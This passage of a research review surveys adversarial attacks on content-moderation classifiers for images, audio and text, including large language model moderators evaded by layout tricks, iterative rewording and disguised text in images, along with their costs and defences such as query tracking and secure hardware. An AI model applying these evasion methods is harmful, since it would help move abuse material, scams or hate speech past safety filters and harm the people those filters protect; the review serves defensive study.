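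The researchers also attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content, using 200 pictures. It was harder to evade than the laboratory models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, in which values change in whole grey levels. The block-based attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reduce the median change to 32 grey levels per value. The low-flag version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The changes were noticeable but did not alter what the pictures showed. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta did then, the first attack uses up 25 accounts per picture and the second 12.

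The same numbers show how much it matters where the classifier runs. Suppose each flag burdens the attacker as much as 1,000 ordinary queries when the classifier runs on a server, but adds no burden when it runs on a phone.

| Attack | Cost on a server | Cost on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 225 queries | 172,225 | 225 |
| Low-flag, 311 queries | 79,311 | 311 |

The ordinary attack costs 765 times as much on the server as on the phone, even before the operator looks for series of similar pictures. The low-flag version is not worth using on the phone. This applies to screening tools like Apple's and Google's, which keep results on the device. If an on-device tool reported every flag, attacking it would cost closer to what attacking a server does, as long as the attacker could not disconnect the phone from the network or block the report.

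For child abuse material, counting one flag as equal to 1,000 queries understates the attacker's risk, because a single flag on a server can lead to a police report. A transfer attack is therefore the only one of the three approaches suited to attacking a filter on a server. Debenedetti and colleagues note that training the substitute model on the server's answers would cause flags again, because the attacker would have to submit prohibited examples to learn how the filter treats them.

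### The three levels of access compared

The figures below come from tests with different models, pictures and limits on the size of the change, so most rows cannot be compared directly. For example, a limit of 2.5 grey levels per value allows a total change of up to 3.9, almost four times the limit in the rows for Zhou and colleagues. The success rate is 50% by definition in the rows for Debenedetti and colleagues, because they counted the queries needed to bring half of the pictures within the limit.

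| Access | Target | Success | Size of change | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Five conventional image-safety classifiers (Qu and colleagues) | 99.7–100% | 2.5 grey levels per value | Up to 100 gradient steps |
| Whole model | Two vision-language models (Qu and colleagues) | 53–84%, best of three attacks | 2.5 grey levels per value | Up to 100 gradient steps |
| Whole model, after conversion | Nine general classifiers (Zhou and colleagues) | 96–100% | Total 1.0 | 400 gradient steps |
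| Substitute chosen to resemble the target | The same nine classifiers (Zhou and colleagues) | 2–41% | Total 1.0 | 400 gradient steps, no queries |
| Substitute with a different architecture | Two-class models (Alecci and colleagues) | Low, often near zero | Heavy distortion allowed | No queries |
| Decisions only | ImageNet classifier (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 50% | 8 grey levels per value | 328 queries, 244 flagged |
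| Decisions only | Commercial nudity detector (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 50% | 32 grey levels per value | 225 queries, 172 flagged; or 311 queries, 79 flagged |

Only the two rows for the nine general classifiers compare different levels of access on the same models at the same size. Effort per picture does not include the one-time work of extracting and converting a model.

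## Experiments on audio and text classifiers

The form in which audio and text reach a content classifier limits what an attacker can change. A recording contains about as many numbers as a picture, but it often passes through compression, a loudspeaker or a phone line before anyone hears it. Text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker cannot change it by arbitrarily small amounts.

### How a content screen processes sound

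A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one moment. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 numbers per second, so a ten-second voice message has 160,000 values, slightly more than the 150,528 in a typical image classifier's input. Some classifiers work on this list directly. For others, software first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, often about 25 milliseconds long, and calculates the strength of each frequency in each slice. The results are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. A classifier can analyse it much like a photograph.

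Copyright detectors reduce the spectrogram further, to a fingerprint. Shazam, the music-recognition company, published a widely used method in 2003. The method keeps only the positions of the peaks, the points louder than everything around them, and turns the peaks in each short stretch into codes. A recording matches a song if enough of their codes agree. The fingerprint resembles a perceptual hash, except that its codes are spread over time, so a short excerpt is enough for a match and an attacker has to spoil codes throughout the song.

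Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, infer from the responses of commercial services that most of them screen for abusive speech by converting the audio to text and then classifying the text. An attacker can make the speech recogniser transcribe the recording incorrectly, or choose words that the text classifier does not flag.

### What an alteration has to survive

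How much of an alteration to a recording reaches the classifier depends on how the recording is delivered. A video site receives an uploaded file almost exactly as the attacker made it. A voice message first goes through compression software, which discards details that listeners are unlikely to notice, the same details in which an attacker would most like to hide a change. If someone plays the recording through a loudspeaker, the room adds echo, and the microphone adds noise and weakens some frequencies. An attacker can prepare for this by calculating a change that works across many simulated rooms and microphones, but such a change generally has to be larger.

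Larger changes are easier to hear. Researchers often measure them by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the change:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(E_speech / E_change), in decibels.

*TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, used a speech-to-change ratio of 27 decibels, which means the change had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech, or 1/22 of its amplitude. About four hours of altered Polish speech scored 0.97 out of 1 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, and 3.0 on PESQ, which estimates sound quality on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. Software calculates both scores by comparing the altered recording with the original, without human listeners. The change may be faintly audible as a steady hiss in the pauses between words.

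### Early attacks on copyright detectors

Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, attacked two commercial systems: the music-recognition service AudioTag and YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID. Both companies keep their methods secret, so the researchers wrote a version of the Shazam method as a small neural network, used it to calculate changes to audio, and applied those changes against both systems in a transfer attack.

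On their own network, they could remove 99% of a song's codes without changing any value by more than 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change they describe as unnoticeable. Moving each peak by a single step was enough on that network, but they expected such small shifts to fail on other systems, so they moved the peaks further from their original positions for the transfer attack.

AudioTag then failed to recognise the songs when the maximum change was 0.03, and Content ID failed at 0.10. Random noise had to reach 0.12 and 0.32 to have the same effect. The calculated changes were only three to four times as efficient as noise, compared with 388 times in the linear picture example. They probably lost much of their advantage because the researchers had to guess how the real systems worked.

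The experiment used 30-second excerpts from two pop songs and included no listening test. The researchers themselves found the changes made to evade AudioTag hard to notice and those made to evade Content ID quite noticeable, though the songs remained easy to recognise. The experiment shows that evasion was possible in 2019, but not how often it would have worked.

Saadatpanah and colleagues also explain why a copyright filter is easier to evade than a music-recognition app. The app can return its best match even when the match is weak, because a wrong song title does no harm. Most uploads to a video site contain no protected music, so a copyright filter that acted on weak matches would block many innocent users. Its operator therefore has to require strong evidence for a match, so an attacker can evade the filter just by weakening that evidence.

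### Detectors of synthetic speech

Recent audio experiments have focused on detectors that judge whether a voice is human or synthetic. Banks and call centres use them to guard against impersonation. For these detectors, evasion means making synthetic speech pass as genuine, and a forced match means making a genuine recording look synthetic.

*Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) measured how playing synthetic speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it affects detection. Across 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, the best detector's equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses synthetic speech as often as it flags genuine speech. Re-recording may destroy an adversarial perturbation, but it can also weaken the detector when the audio contains no such perturbation.

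Poor sound was only part of the reason. Listeners rated recordings from the different combinations on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scores ranged from below 2 to above 4. The correlation between these scores and the detector's accuracy was 0.42, so perceived sound quality accounts for only about 18% of the variation in accuracy.

Everyday processing can have a similar effect. *DeePen* (2025) found that slight alterations got synthetic speech past both commercial and freely available detectors. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) automated the search for such alterations and tested them on the detector that their company, Resemble AI, sells. Their software combined two or three steps from a library of 35 kinds of processing, including compression, noise and echo. Before querying the detector, it discarded any candidate in which a speech recogniser got 15% or more of the words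 wrong or the speaker no longer sounded like the same person. Of 17,405 candidates, 4,847 passed.

The 100 largest changes in the detector's score all affected genuine speech. The most effective combination of two processing steps raised a genuine recording's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detector classified it as synthetic. Someone could use this to discredit an authentic recording. Müller and colleagues suspect that the processing leaves traces resembling the glitches of early speech generators.

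This does not contradict *DeePen*. The ranking shows that forced matches were easier than evasion, but *Proteus* gives no success rate for evasion. The test also used only four genuine and four synthetic recordings, with about 600 queries per recording and no human listeners. Müller and colleagues do not report how often a combination that works on one recording also works on another, so it is unclear whether an attacker would have to repeat the search for every recording.

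*Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) avoids that repetition by altering the speech generator instead of the recording. It retrains the vocoder, the part that produces the final sound, to lower the scores of one or more detectors. Everything the generator produces afterwards contains the alteration, and the retraining even improved the sound in a listening test. Almost all of the work happens only once. But the training needs gradients from a detector, so a company that put its detector on phones could be giving attackers access to them.

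Training detectors on altered recordings helps only partly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), the equal error rate after such training was still 28% for detectors that use the raw recording and 18% for those that use a spectrogram. In the same benchmark, calculated changes preserved sound quality better than simple edits such as shifting the pitch.

### Abusive speech and scam calls

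Wang and colleagues examined about 1,600 altered clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to find out how people evade filters for abusive speech. They identified 14 kinds of edits, such as changing the speed, adding noise or replacing a word with a similar-sounding one. They then used text-to-speech software to record abusive, pornographic and spam messages, kept the recordings that commercial services flagged, and applied the edits to them.

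| Service | Language | Edited recordings that passed, averaged over all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Nextdata | Chinese | 16.7% |
| Assembly AI | English | 18.3% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% |
| Gladia | English | 38.6% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% |

These averages understate the risk, because an attacker would choose the most effective edit instead of a random one. For every service and type of content, at least one edit let 60% or more of the recordings evade detection, and in some cases all of them. Each of these tests used between 33 and 99 recordings.

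Three people rated 2,000 of the edited recordings on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.91 for whether the content was still toxic and 4.29 for how recognisable it was. These averages combine all the edits, so the most effective edits may have been harder to understand than the rest.

Wang and colleagues compared these edits with calculated attacks on research models. The edits got 57% of English and 41% of Chinese recordings past the models with one query each, while gradient attacks succeeded in 79% to 91% of cases. Two query-based attacks succeeded in only 11% to 35%, but the researchers stopped them after ten rounds. Comparable attacks on images needed hundreds or thousands of queries, so an attacker who kept querying could probably do much better.

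In a separate test, the researchers retrained a voice-safety model from the games platform Roblox on the edited recordings. Before retraining, each edit caused the model to miss between 20% and 100% of insulting or pornographic recordings. Afterwards, it missed at most 15% in all cases but one, where it missed 40%. The test used the same kinds of edits as the training, so it does not show how the model would handle new ones.

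No published experiment appears to have tested an audio classifier that runs on a phone. The closest substitutes are models that anyone can download, such as Roblox's. Tests on these models can show what an attacker with a copy can do, but not how a phone's microphone, call compression or limited computing power would change the result.

Research on scam calls has an even larger gap, because the available experiment used no sound. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) used commercial language models to reword transcripts of real Korean scam calls, hiding the obvious signs of fraud and adding friendly small talk. They tested the reworded transcripts on ten simple text classifiers of a kind that could run on a victim's phone or at a telephone company. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 81.4%, with losses for individual classifiers ranging from 3 to 31 percentage points.

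Rewording a transcript took 8.6 seconds and cost $0.007 on average, so rewording all 609 would cost about $4. A scammer could also reuse one script for many calls. However, the researchers used only text-comparison software to check whether the meaning was preserved, and nobody tested whether the reworded calls would still deceive a victim. The language model that evaded the classifiers most often also changed the meaning the most. A real caller has to respond to what the victim says, and may return to phrases that a classifier recognises.

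### Why text has no small changes

A text classifier splits a message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The gradient shows how to shift these numbers to lower the score. But the shifted numbers usually don't correspond to any token, so the attacker has to switch to a different token, whose effect on the score may be quite unlike the gradient's estimate.

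The number of possible word substitutions grows quickly with message length. If each word in a 20-word message has ten possible replacements, there are 10²⁰ versions. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer had to make a similar choice among individual words, and needed more than 100,000 queries when the dictionary was large.

However, text gives the attacker more freedom than images do. A message can change completely as long as the reader still gets the point, whereas an altered picture must still look much like the original. The attacker can alter characters, replace them with look-alikes, reword the message or put it inside an image.

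### Altered characters

If someone writes "idi0t" with a zero, a reader can still easily understand it, but the software may split the word into tokens that have little to do with insults. Look-alike symbols are harder to spot. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so the software treats it as a different character.

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues tested a range of hate-speech classifiers against many attacks. According to *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), most of the classifiers performed similarly after standard training, even when the training data included adversarial examples. Switching to another classifier would therefore have given little protection. In 2022, Boucher and colleagues showed that a few invisible or look-alike characters could mislead commercial language software without visibly changing the text.

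Altered text still got past some classifiers in later experiments. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, report that their best attack got 86.8% of hateful texts past detection. *HateBench* (2025) found that most attacks on hate-speech detectors needed more than 100 queries per text. In its human check of a sample of 30 texts, every attack except paraphrasing left 71% to 100% of its successful versions as hateful as before. Without such a check, a success rate can include texts that passed because they had become harmless or unreadable.

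Newer moderators seem to be more robust to altered spelling. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three older attacks on 13 current text moderators, including commercial services. On 12 of them, at most 39% of the altered messages passed. This overstates the attacks' effect, because the moderators also missed some of the original messages. For example, one moderator let 38% of the altered messages through, but it had already missed between 25% and 55% of the unaltered ones, depending on the type of content.

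### Text that people read and models miss

Yang and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads the words of a short harmful message through a harmless text, such as a hotel review, and uses layout and formatting to draw readers' attention to those words. A reader can pick out the message, but a moderator that goes through the text in order processes mostly harmless words.

The researchers began with 108 combinations of layout and formatting. In a first study, 120 people compared them in pairs, and the researchers kept the 21 easiest to read. In a second study, 250 people looked for harmful content in texts on their phones and typed what they found. For ten combinations, at least 80% of readers recognised the hidden message.

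With the best combination, readers recognised the message 92% of the time. With a single attempt, none of the ten moderators tested flagged more than 17% of these texts in any category, and three flagged none. The same moderators had flagged 45% to 100% of the original messages. With three attempts using different combinations, more than 99% of texts got past the moderators, and readers still recognised at least 86%.

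The researchers had told participants to look for harmful content, so someone scrolling through reviews might miss more of it. But participants reported harmful content only about 3% of the time in two control studies where every text was harmless, so they were not simply guessing.

Mixing the harmful words into a harmless text got about 70% of messages past one commercial service. Formatting, besides helping readers, raised this to 99%. A moderator could try to counter the attack by analysing an image of the message as displayed. An on-device classifier would be well placed to do this, because the phone has to display the message anyway, but it would have to read text in images reliably.

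### Rewording with feedback

An attacker can also keep rewriting a message until it passes. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *EvoHarmBench* with 5,002 Chinese posts that had evaded moderation on real platforms until users reported them. They sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and tricks. For each group, a language model proposed a way to rewrite the posts, then refined it over 12 rounds based on which versions the moderator blocked.

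On average, 80.3% of the rewritten posts got past seven large language models and kept a recognisable harmful meaning, with rates ranging from 73.0% to 88.8%. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Abusive language was the hardest to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 91.7% for pornographic content. This may be because insults depend more on particular words, while people can advertise sex or gambling in code.

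A language model judged whether the harmful meaning had survived. People who checked a sample disagreed with about 16% of the cases it had counted as recognisable. Jian and colleagues still regard 80.3% as a cautious estimate, because the model more often missed a meaning that people could see. The figure may include posts that the moderator would have missed without any rewriting, so it is not a strict attack success rate.

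The attack found one way of rewriting for a whole group of posts, so some of the work does not have to be repeated for each post. In 139 of the 229 groups, more than 80% of posts passed. Blocking a single post would not stop an attacker who can rewrite the next one in the same way.

### Text inside images

Many platforms now use multimodal models, which process both pictures and text, to moderate images. In *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues tested six of these models on 1,700 images that contained harmful text. In some images, the text was tiny, partly covered, handwritten or close in colour to the background. In others, parts of a landscape formed the letters, or the message was hidden in a harmless-looking document or puzzle. The researchers kept an image only if at least two of the three people who examined it agreed on what it said.

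The models classified most of the images as safe, from 84.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 98.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5. To find out why, the researchers also asked each model to write down the text it saw. When letters formed part of a landscape, GPT-5 could copy the text in only 0.3% of cases. When the message was in plain sight but disguised as part of an everyday object, GPT-5 copied it in 58% of cases but still classified 99% of those images as safe, so better text recognition would solve only part of the problem.

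These rates cover all of the images, including any whose text a model would not have flagged even in plain print. Some models may have been unlikely to flag text in any form, so the disguise may not explain every failure.

Asking one model to examine each image step by step lowered the attack's success from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised false alarms on harmless images from 1.5% to 4.2%. Retraining a smaller model on half of the images lowered the attack's success on the other half from 95.0% to 13.5%, but raised false alarms from 1.6% to 8.2%. However, the share of images whose text the retrained model could read rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise the style of the images instead of the messages. If so, someone could force a match by putting a harmless message in the same style.

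### Effort per item in images, audio and text

The table compares the effort required for some of these results with that required for a query attack on images from the previous section. The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different targets and definitions of success.

| Medium | Attack and target | Share that passed | Effort per item | Check that the content survived |
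|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Query attack on a commercial nudity detector (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 50% | 225 queries | Limit on the change to each pixel value |
| Audio | Common edits against five commercial services (Wang and colleagues) | 17–51%, averaged over edits | 1 query | Three people rated a sample |
| Audio | Gradient attacks on research models (Wang and colleagues) | 79–91% | 4–10 queries | Limit on the size of the change |
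| Text | Reworded scam transcripts against ten simple classifiers (Li, Manickam and colleagues) | About 19% | 9 seconds, less than 1 cent, no queries | Software compared the meaning |
| Text | Layout and formatting against 13 moderators (Yang and colleagues) | Over 99% | Up to 3 queries | 250 readers tested the layouts |
| Text | Repeated rewording against seven large language models (Jian and colleagues) | 80% | 12 rounds, shared by a group of posts | A language model, with human checks on a sample |
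| Text in images | Disguised text against six multimodal models (Li, Ma and colleagues) | 84.5–98.6% | No queries | At least two of three people agreed on the text |

Differences in study design explain much of the gap between 225 queries for an image and one to three for audio or text. The image attack had to stay within a numerical limit on pixel changes, while the text attacks only had to keep the message understandable to people. Images can also be easy to disguise when they only have to remain recognizable to people, as the common edit in Madden and colleagues' test of perceptual hashes showed.

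The studies also count success differently. Yang and colleagues count a text as a success if any of three versions passes, whereas the averages for the five audio services weight every edit equally, including those that fail. If the audio study had counted the best of three edits, its success rates would have been higher.

Text has no equivalent of the tiny pixel changes used against image classifiers, but a language model can now reword a message in seconds without access to the classifier. Small changes are possible in audio, but compression or playback may remove them before the recording reaches the classifier. Attackers who can't control these steps are better off with edits that survive them, though such edits are often audible.

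These low-query attacks also weaken one advantage of running a screen on a server. If each flag again counts as 1,000 queries, and a server flags the first two versions of a message but passes the third, the attacker's total is 2,003, compared with 172,225 for the ordinary image attack. Query limits hardly affect an attacker who needs only three queries, although a single flag can still be too risky for one who shares illegal material.

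A phone's limited computing power may still matter. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) tested ten detectors and found that larger ones tended to withstand everyday distortion better. In Jian and colleagues' experiment, the attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases against smaller language models and 80.3% against large ones, and training the smaller ones on real moderation data barely helped. But size made almost no difference when the text was disguised in images, where the attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases against a model with 8 billion parameters and 90.4% against one from the same family with 235 billion. Even the smallest language model Jian and colleagues tested had 4 billion parameters, so many phones would need a smaller one.

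## Tests of defences available to servers and to devices

The operator of a server-side filter can watch an attack as it happens and change the filter in response, while a phone maker has to protect a model that the attacker already holds. The two therefore rely on mostly different defences, though a few work on both servers and devices.

Tests of a defence reveal little unless they use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get around it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a re-examination of more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks. Most of the models were over 10 percentage points less robust than earlier tests had suggested.

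### Recognising runs of similar queries

A query attack submits many variants of one picture, and a server can look for that pattern. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the process of building an adversarial example instead of the finished example, because defences against white-box attacks kept failing.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made this practical for large services. The software rounds a picture's pixel values so that small changes disappear, computes one-way hashes of many short segments, and keeps some of the hashes as a fingerprint. If enough of the fingerprint matches that of an earlier query, the server rejects the new one. The server compares each query with all users' earlier queries, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. In tests, Blacklight usually detected attacks that normally need thousands of queries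 after two to six. When the server rejected every query that Blacklight detected, no attack succeeded.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers can exploit a stateful defence's rejections of similar queries. They used the rejections to learn how different two queries had to be to avoid rejection, then spaced out the attack's remaining queries accordingly. They adapted six attacks in this way and tested each on 100 ImageNet pictures. Against Blacklight, the success rates rose from 0% to between 38% and 100%. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost between $1 and $18 per picture.

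When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight reject queries that were less similar to each other, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million harmless pictures. One attack succeeded 96% of the time when PDQ was used to compare the queries, and another succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with a second detector. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

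*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports the best recent result for the defence. Its method adds secret randomness to the comparison, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn how different queries must be to avoid detection. It then examines the classifier's scores for each group of similar queries. Each query in an attack depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern over time that a series of similar harmless pictures should not show. Blacklight flagged at least 96 of 100 series of camera stills as attacks, while the new method flagged none.

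Lee and colleagues tried only two adaptive attacks on this method, using 20 pictures from each of two collections, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. Both attacks are slow, needing 20,000 to 35,000 queries even against an undefended classifier. The method took about 45 queries on average to detect an attack on ImageNet pictures, and a newer attack may finish before then.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Blacklight detected about 77% of their attempts at first, but none after they added random noise to the queries. With a limit of 100 queries, 41% to 43% of the attempts succeeded, and the median successful attempt took about 30 queries. Lee and colleagues tested their method against older attacks, so it is unclear whether it would stop this one.

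### Hiding scores, limiting queries and banning accounts

A server can return only its decision and keep the score secret, which stops attacks that need scores but not those that work from decisions. In Feng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, one adapted attack that used scores succeeded in 84% of cases with an average of 173 queries. Another that used only decisions succeeded in 93% of cases but needed 1,006 queries.

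Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, seeing only the top label each service returned. One version of their attack changed each value by at most 13 grey levels and succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases with about 20 queries. Any change of label counted as a success, so this was easier than making a nude picture pass as harmless. The commercial nudity detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked required 225 queries and much larger changes.

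Query limits work by slowing an attack down. Blacklight regularly deletes its old fingerprints, so a patient attacker could wait for each deletion before sending another query. With one deletion a day, the fastest attack that Blacklight's designers knew of would have taken about three years. An attack that needs only 20 queries would take less than three weeks.

Account bans make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how difficult it is to open another account. Feng and colleagues tested a filter that bans an account whose queries look too similar to one another. The attacks still succeeded in at least 98% of cases, using up between 2 and 21 accounts per picture. Bans therefore add little protection if a service asks only for an email address, but verifying identity can make 21 accounts very hard to obtain.

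### Larger models, quick replacement and human review

Servers can run larger models than phones, and larger models seem to slow attackers down. With 100 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled a large vision-language model on 50% of pictures and a much smaller classifier on 66%. With 1,000 queries, they fooled the large model on 79% and the small one on 98%, and with 40,000 queries they fooled the large model on every picture too. They used different picture collections for the two models, so size may not explain the whole gap. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Old Tricks, New Models* that switching to a filter based on a large general-purpose model does not by itself protect reliably against attacks, and they recommend using one as one layer among several.

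Adding a second classifier forces the attacker to fool both, but it also produces more false alarms if either one can flag a picture. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 2% of them. An attacker who can query the pair can treat it as one classifier and search for a picture that passes both.

Server operators can also replace a filter for all users at once. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tries to trigger the moderation of image-editing services on purpose, notes that providers may change their moderation without announcing it. Its final figures come from a rerun of all the experiments on 10 June 2026. Switching to a different architecture may stop more old attacks than retraining the same network, because success in the 2023 transfer experiments by Alecci, Conti and colleagues depended most on whether two models had the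 same architecture.

Human reviewers can recognise the content of an adversarial example, because the alteration is designed to fool a model, not a person. They usually see only what the filter flags, though, so they can correct forced matches but not evasion. If they also checked one in 1,000 unflagged uploads, they would find about one in 1,000 of the pictures that evaded the filter. Reviewing everything by hand would be too slow and expensive, as Alecci and colleagues note, and would expose reviewers to more harmful material. User reports can direct reviewers to the right items, but people who willingly exchange abuse material will not report each other.

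### Encrypting a model that has to run

The simplest way to protect a model on a phone is to encrypt its file, so that someone who copies it gets only scrambled data. But the classifier multiplies pixel values by its weights, and encrypted weights normally give meaningless results. The phone therefore needs access to the key so it can decrypt the weights before using them. An attacker with full control of the phone's software may be able to read the decrypted weights at that point. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but requires far more computing power.

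Obfuscation disguises a model's structure or weights so that a copy is hard to understand. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of attacks and defences for models on devices. In one, researchers automatically reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), despite protections that included encryption and obfuscation. In another, a team recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy. Some other methods, such as reading models from a phone's memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

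Encryption and obfuscation increase the work needed to obtain a model, but only the first attacker has to do it. They do not stop anyone from using the phone normally and observing which pictures it flags.

### What secure hardware changes

Many phone processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area with its own protected memory. *TensorShield* (2025) explains that ordinary software can reach this area only through a controlled call. If the phone decrypts and uses the classifier's weights only inside the TEE, even someone who controls the operating system should not be able to read them.

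This can leave an attacker with black-box methods such as transfer attacks, which were much less successful in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. But secure memory may be too small for a large model. *Amulet* (2025) notes that most existing methods therefore load the model in parts, and that some protect only certain layers. Other schemes keep disguised weights outside the secure area and the keys inside. The phone then has to move data into the secure area for each decryption, which slows it down considerably, according to *MirageNet* (2026). Some of the designs that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed run a deliberately weakened network outside the secure area and correct its answers with a small secret network inside. Anyone who copies the weakened network gets a poor classifier, although it might still be a useful substitute model for a transfer attack.

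A compact nudity classifier is more likely than a language model to fit inside a phone's secure hardware. *THEMIS* (2025) describes such hardware as robust protection but says that few mobile apps use it, partly because supporting third-party models is complicated. That complication should matter less for a company that makes both the phone and its content classifier.

Protecting a model's weights completely does not hide its answers. *TensorShield* describes how an attacker can query a protected model and train a substitute on its answers. Query attacks also still work, and one that needs 20 queries can take only a few seconds on a phone.

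A phone could in principle track queries itself. Lee and colleagues' method needed at most about 25 megabytes of memory and roughly 5 milliseconds per query on a server processor, though it would need testing on phones. Running it in a phone's secure area might stop someone from testing hundreds of variants on that phone. But an attacker could spread the queries over several phones, and nobody could compare the records if they never left the devices.

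### Tampering and different models for different phones

Even when a model's weights are hidden, a device owner can change the software around it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe one attack that inserted hidden behaviour into the models of 54 of 116 Android apps. Another attack, which altered the step that prepares pictures for the model, worked on 82% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the model. These were ordinary apps, and a phone maker's system software may be much harder to change.

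An integrity check compares software with an approved version and blocks it if the two differ. A check that covers only the model file will miss changes to the code that prepares pictures for the model, so it has to cover every step from receiving a picture to acting on the result. It also has to run where the phone's owner cannot alter it, such as in secure hardware or on a server that refuses messages from modified phones.

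A maker could also give different phones different models to stop people from using their own phones to prepare attacks. The 2023 transfer experiments suggest that this would help most if the models had different architectures. The maker would have to check each model's accuracy, and an attacker could still buy several phones and look for an alteration that fools all their models.

There is little research on defences against adversarially crafted media. About a third of the attack papers in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review concern adversarial attacks, but the review assigns no defence paper to that category. Half of the defences aim to protect intellectual property, which may keep competitors from copying a model but not make its decisions more reliable.

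### Detecting attacks from a chip's power use

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects adversarial examples by measuring a chip's power use. An adversarial example activates a network's neurons in an unusual pattern, so the chip processes different numbers and uses slightly different amounts of power. AdvScan first records the chip's power use for about 100 harmless inputs of each class. When the network assigns a new input to a class, AdvScan compares the chip's power use for that input with the records for that class and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

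In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 attacks and raised no false alarms. It added about 1.6 milliseconds to a classification that took 1 millisecond. The tests used very simple material, namely handwritten digits, 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and short spoken commands. People's photos vary far more, and an unusual but harmless one might also produce unusual power use. A phone chip also runs many programs at once, which could obscure the signal. The method needs new reference measurements for every combination of chip and model, and may need them again as a chip ages.

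Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and weakened each alteration until the detector no longer flagged it. By that point, the alteration no longer fooled the classifier. But this attacker did not search for alterations that would both fool the classifier and keep power use normal, as a more determined attacker would.

AdvScan assumes that the device's owner is the defender and that the attacker cannot touch the hardware. These assumptions hold when a stranger sends an altered picture to someone else's phone, but not when the owner wants to evade the screening, because the owner could disable the detector.

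### Adversarial training and input processing

Adversarial training can protect both servers and phones, and unlike encryption it still helps after an attacker has obtained the weights. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models. The table gives averages for three image datasets. The attack success rates follow from the two accuracy figures, and the last column covers only models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same architecture.

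| Pictures | Largest change per value | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost through the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 grey levels | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 grey levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 grey levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% | 8.5 points |

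The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of pictures correctly without an attack and 75.3% under attack, so the attack succeeded on about 20% of the pictures the model had classified correctly. White-box attacks on the five conventional image-safety classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, with changes of only 2.5 grey levels. The tasks differ, but the results show that adversarial training provides protection. It also helps against query attacks. With up to 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained model on about half of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 96% to 98% for an ordinary model.

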